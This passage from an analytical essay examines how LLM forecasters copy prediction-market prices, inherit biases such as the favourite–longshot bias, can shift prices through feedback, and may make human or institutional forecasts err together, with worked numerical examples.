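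Two forecasters came close to beating even the newer price. Cassi's system had a squared error 0.022 lower than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these p-values need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but less so for Cassi, which drew attention by ranking first on largely the same questions.

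In the institute's own posts, Bastani and colleagues confirm that tournament prompts contain a price that is typically ten days old, and that the scoring adjusts for the market's error. They don't report the count of 442, which comes from Dominus's calculation. The institute doesn't seem to have published a reply, although Dominus writes that it explained its scoring when asked and had already disclosed the main effects. Bastani and colleagues had warned that copying reveals little about a model's ability, and pointed readers to a "baseline" leaderboard where models don't see prices. According to Dominus, the institute plans to retire that leaderboard.

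A model's forecasts can be less accurate than market prices and still contain information that the prices lack. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system did slightly worse than prices on questions from heavily traded markets, but that combining its forecasts with the prices did better than the prices alone. A model that only copied the prices couldn't produce that gain. For example, if the price has a mean squared error of 0.080, the model has one of 0.100, and the average product of their errors is 0.070, then a forecast that gives the price three-quarters of the weight and the model one-quarter has a mean squared error of 0.0775.

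Models may also find market prices through search. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions matched the market but didn't beat it. According to its written reasoning, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers for the April 2026 meeting. A test that removes the price from the prompt but leaves search on may therefore still measure the market's bias instead of the model's.

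### Biases that a copier inherits

The best-known bias in betting prices is the favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) looked for it in about 588 million Polymarket trades by comparing what buyers paid with what each contract paid out. They counted purchases below 10 cents as long shots and those at 90 cents or more as favourites.

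The result depends on how they average. The signed errors below are the price minus the outcome, in percentage points.

| What gets equal weight | Return on long shots | Signed error, long shots | Return on favourites | Signed error, favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −0.24 | +0.3% | −0.27 |
| Each purchase, by size | −19.3% | +0.23 | +0.8% | −0.82 |
| Each event, with its contracts grouped | +4.1% | −0.20 | +0.4% | −0.39 |

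The 19.3% loss is large but uncertain, with a 95% interval from −47% to +8%. Return and signed error differ so much because long shots are cheap. The pooled figures imply that the average long shot cost about 1.2 cents and should have cost about 0.96 cents. Buyers lost about a fifth of their money on average, but a model that used the price as its probability would have been off by about a quarter of a percentage point.

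Grouping changes the sign because some events have many contracts. A presidential election might have one contract for each of a dozen candidates, nearly all of whom must lose. Counting each contract separately gives that election a dozen times the weight of an event with one contract, and events with many contracts had lower returns on long shots.

The bias is clearer in politics. Buyers of political long shots lost 16% when each contract had equal weight and 46% when purchases were pooled, both statistically significant. Because these contracts cost at most 10 cents, a 46% loss means the price was less than five points too high. A model that copied political prices would therefore lean slightly towards Yes on questions about unlikely events. Sports, the biggest category by money, showed no clear sign of the bias.

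A separate worry is that prices reflect traders' politics. Before the 2024 presidential election, markets gave Trump a better chance than the main poll-based models did, and critics blamed the markets' young, male traders. Crane and Strumpf (2026) tested this in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* with trading records that the exchange Kalshi supplied. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. But the money came mostly from Democratic areas, and people who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris.

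Partly because the markets were more accurate than poll-based models, Crane and Strumpf conclude that traders' preferences didn't bias prices. Kalshi's Brier score for the national race was 0.185, while three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. This is weak evidence, because the difference amounts to seven points on a single election. A forecast of 57% for Trump scores 0.185 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so a market with a seven-point bias towards Trump would have scored just as well.

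Crane and Strumpf's evidence about who set the prices is better. Among casual traders, those from Republican areas were about seven percentage points more likely to back Republicans. There was no such link among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume. Home area is only a rough guide to a trader's politics, but it did show a link among casual traders. Crane and Strumpf also cite a study of returns from 1880 to 2025, which doesn't depend on one election and found no sign of markets overpricing candidates of the left or the right.

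Small or restricted markets seem less reliable. In 2016, PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, and registered Republicans there put 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. In 24 House races in 2024, where Kalshi's contracts attracted $236,000 in total, its prices scored 0.241 and the poll-based model FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 (lower is better). A model that copies prices from markets like these may pick up larger errors than one that copies the price of a presidential election.

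### When forecasters move the price they copy

Pure copying leaves a price where it was. The price can drift if models read it, add a small lean and then trade on the result. Suppose the price equals the average forecast of all traders, weighted by their money, a simplification that Crane and Strumpf also use. Independent traders correctly put an event at 40%. LLM traders take whatever the current price is and add two percentage points. If *s* is the LLMs' share of the money, the price *P* settles where

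*P* = (1 − *s*) × 40 + *s*(*P* + 2),

which gives *P* = 40 + 2*s*/(1 − *s*). With half the money, the LLMs raise the price by two points. With 90%, they raise it by 18, because each of them treats the others' lean as information and adds its own. A lean of two points is realistic, since models that saw recent prices for territorial contracts on the war in Ukraine still predicted later prices about two points too high.

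In a real market, a trader would probably notice the mispricing. With the price at 58 cents, a contract on No costs 42 cents and pays a dollar 60% of the time, so a trader who knows the true probability expects to gain 18 cents. Traders who buy No push the price back down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that this makes markets a good way to settle disputes between biased AIs, because the AI that wins money from the others is the one to believe. AI also makes forecasting so cheap that hundreds of agents could bet on questions that nobody researches today.

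Some people claim to be making these profits already. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that there was little easy money left. This is the founder's own account, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about their results. But if his account is true, the bot must have found many wrong prices.

Traders seeking profit correct large pricing errors better than small ones. Betting against the average long shot in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's pooled data means paying about 98.8 cents for an expected gain of 0.23 cents, before fees. Few traders would tie up their money for that. But this can't fully explain why long shots stay overpriced, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long shots did no better in events where traders need less cash to bet against them.

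The correction also requires a trader who disagrees with the price. If the biggest traders all ran similar models, they would see a biased price as fair and not trade against it. In the simulated market of ten Llama copies, trading produced no better answers than asking one copy.

### Whether people follow the models

Consulting the same LLM can make each person's forecasts more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. Suppose 100 people make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of their forecasts has a typical error of two points. If each person averages their own forecast with one from a shared model, whose independent error has a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical individual error falls from 20 points to 12.5. But the typical error of the group's average rises from two points to about 7.6, because every answer includes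 half of the model's error. Real people's errors aren't independent, so the loss of accuracy would be smaller, but an experiment that measured only individual accuracy would not detect it.

Spiro looked for signs that models were already pulling human forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro took the community's last forecast before 1 November 2022 and its first after 1 February 2023. The forecasts did tend to move in the direction of the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models' forecasts also pointed towards the truth, and people would have moved that way anyway as news arrived. To separate the two, Spiro fitted the equation

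shift = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (model's forecast − old forecast).

The last coefficient measures how strongly the models' forecasts pulled the community's forecast towards them. If a model was 20 percentage points above the community, the estimate implies that the community moved about half a point towards it. This effect is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36), and the 95% interval runs from half a point away from the model to one and a half points towards it. The study therefore makes a strong pull unlikely, at least for this group over those three months, but it can't rule out a weak one.

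The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise that chance to 80%, but by the paper's own figures, 500 would raise it to only about 46%, and reaching 80% would take about 1,300.

A more basic problem is that the study used forecasts from models such as GPT-4o, which nobody could consult in February 2023. If the original ChatGPT would have given different answers, the study tested whether the community moved toward the wrong forecasts. The newer models had also learned about that winter's events from their training data, so their forecasts could match the community's movements just because both reflected the same news. That would make the models look influential when they weren't.

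Metaculus is also an unlikely place to find the effect. Its forecasters are experienced, and in Spiro's data the community was far more accurate than any of the models. The community forecast is a median weighted toward recent forecasts, so it may barely move if a minority copies a chatbot. Spiro also found no change in how much the community forecasts varied from question to question, but testing whether people had started to agree more would require comparing individual forecasts on the same question.

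Experiments can measure influence more directly by giving a model's forecasts to some people and not to others. Spiro cites a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger, Park, Karger and Tetlock, which, according to its title, found that LLM assistants improve human forecasting accuracy. To test whether people also adopt a model's bias, an experimenter could raise the model's forecasts by ten points for one group and lower them by ten for another. If the groups' answers then differed by six points, people would be adopting 30% of the 20-point difference in bias.

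Astral Codex Ten expects people to accept a figure such as 11% more readily from a machine than from a human expert, because they already imagine AI thinking in precise numbers. This is conjecture, and the author's own behaviour is mixed evidence for it. He asked two AI systems and a human superforecaster whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The superforecaster gave 5–10%. The AI systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and he found their similar answers encouraging. But when the same two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance to a treaty that his own movement was working towards, he decided the question was probably outside their expertise.

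### What this could mean for governments, courts and banks

Spiro warns that shared errors could become a systemic risk in finance, intelligence and government. Spiro bases this warning on analogies with farms that all grow the same crop and banks that all use the same risk model, but doesn't document any institution that made a bad decision because of an LLM forecast. Researchers have documented some of the steps that could lead to this harm, such as models repeating prices and models from different companies being biased in the same direction, but the harm itself is hypothetical.

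When many users share a forecaster, they tend to be wrong at the same time, even if they are wrong no more often. Suppose 100 banks each have a 10% chance of badly misjudging a type of loan. If they judge independently, about ten will be wrong, and more than 20 almost never will. If they all rely on one equally accurate forecast, there is a 90% chance that none is wrong and a 10% chance that all 100 are. The average is ten in both cases, but an economy can absorb ten failing banks much more easily than 100.

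When people rely on the same forecast, they also lose the protection of a second opinion. If five lenders each reject 10% of sound businesses independently, all five will reject only one sound business in 100,000. If they all use the same forecast, all five will reject one in ten. Similarly, a minister who hears from three agencies that the risk of war is 80% may take their agreement as confirmation, even if all three got the figure from the same model.

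Acting on a forecast can also remove the evidence that it was wrong. Suppose both sides in a £100,000 lawsuit consult a model that gives the claimant a 50% chance of winning, when the true chance is 30%. They may settle for about £50,000 instead of £30,000, and there will be no judgment to check the forecast against. Or suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but a model publishes a forecast of 30%, and depositors withdraw enough money to raise the chance to 30%. Over many such banks, the model's mean signed error would be zero, even though its forecasts had caused two-thirds of the failures.

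An institution may still be better off with a biased model than without one. If officials overestimate by 30 percentage points the chance that their projects will finish on time, and the model overestimates it by 10, following the model removes two-thirds of the error. To keep opinions independent, the institution could have staff record their own forecasts before they see the model's. Staff could also note which models and market prices each forecast drew on, so that the institution can check whether matching forecasts came from separate sources.
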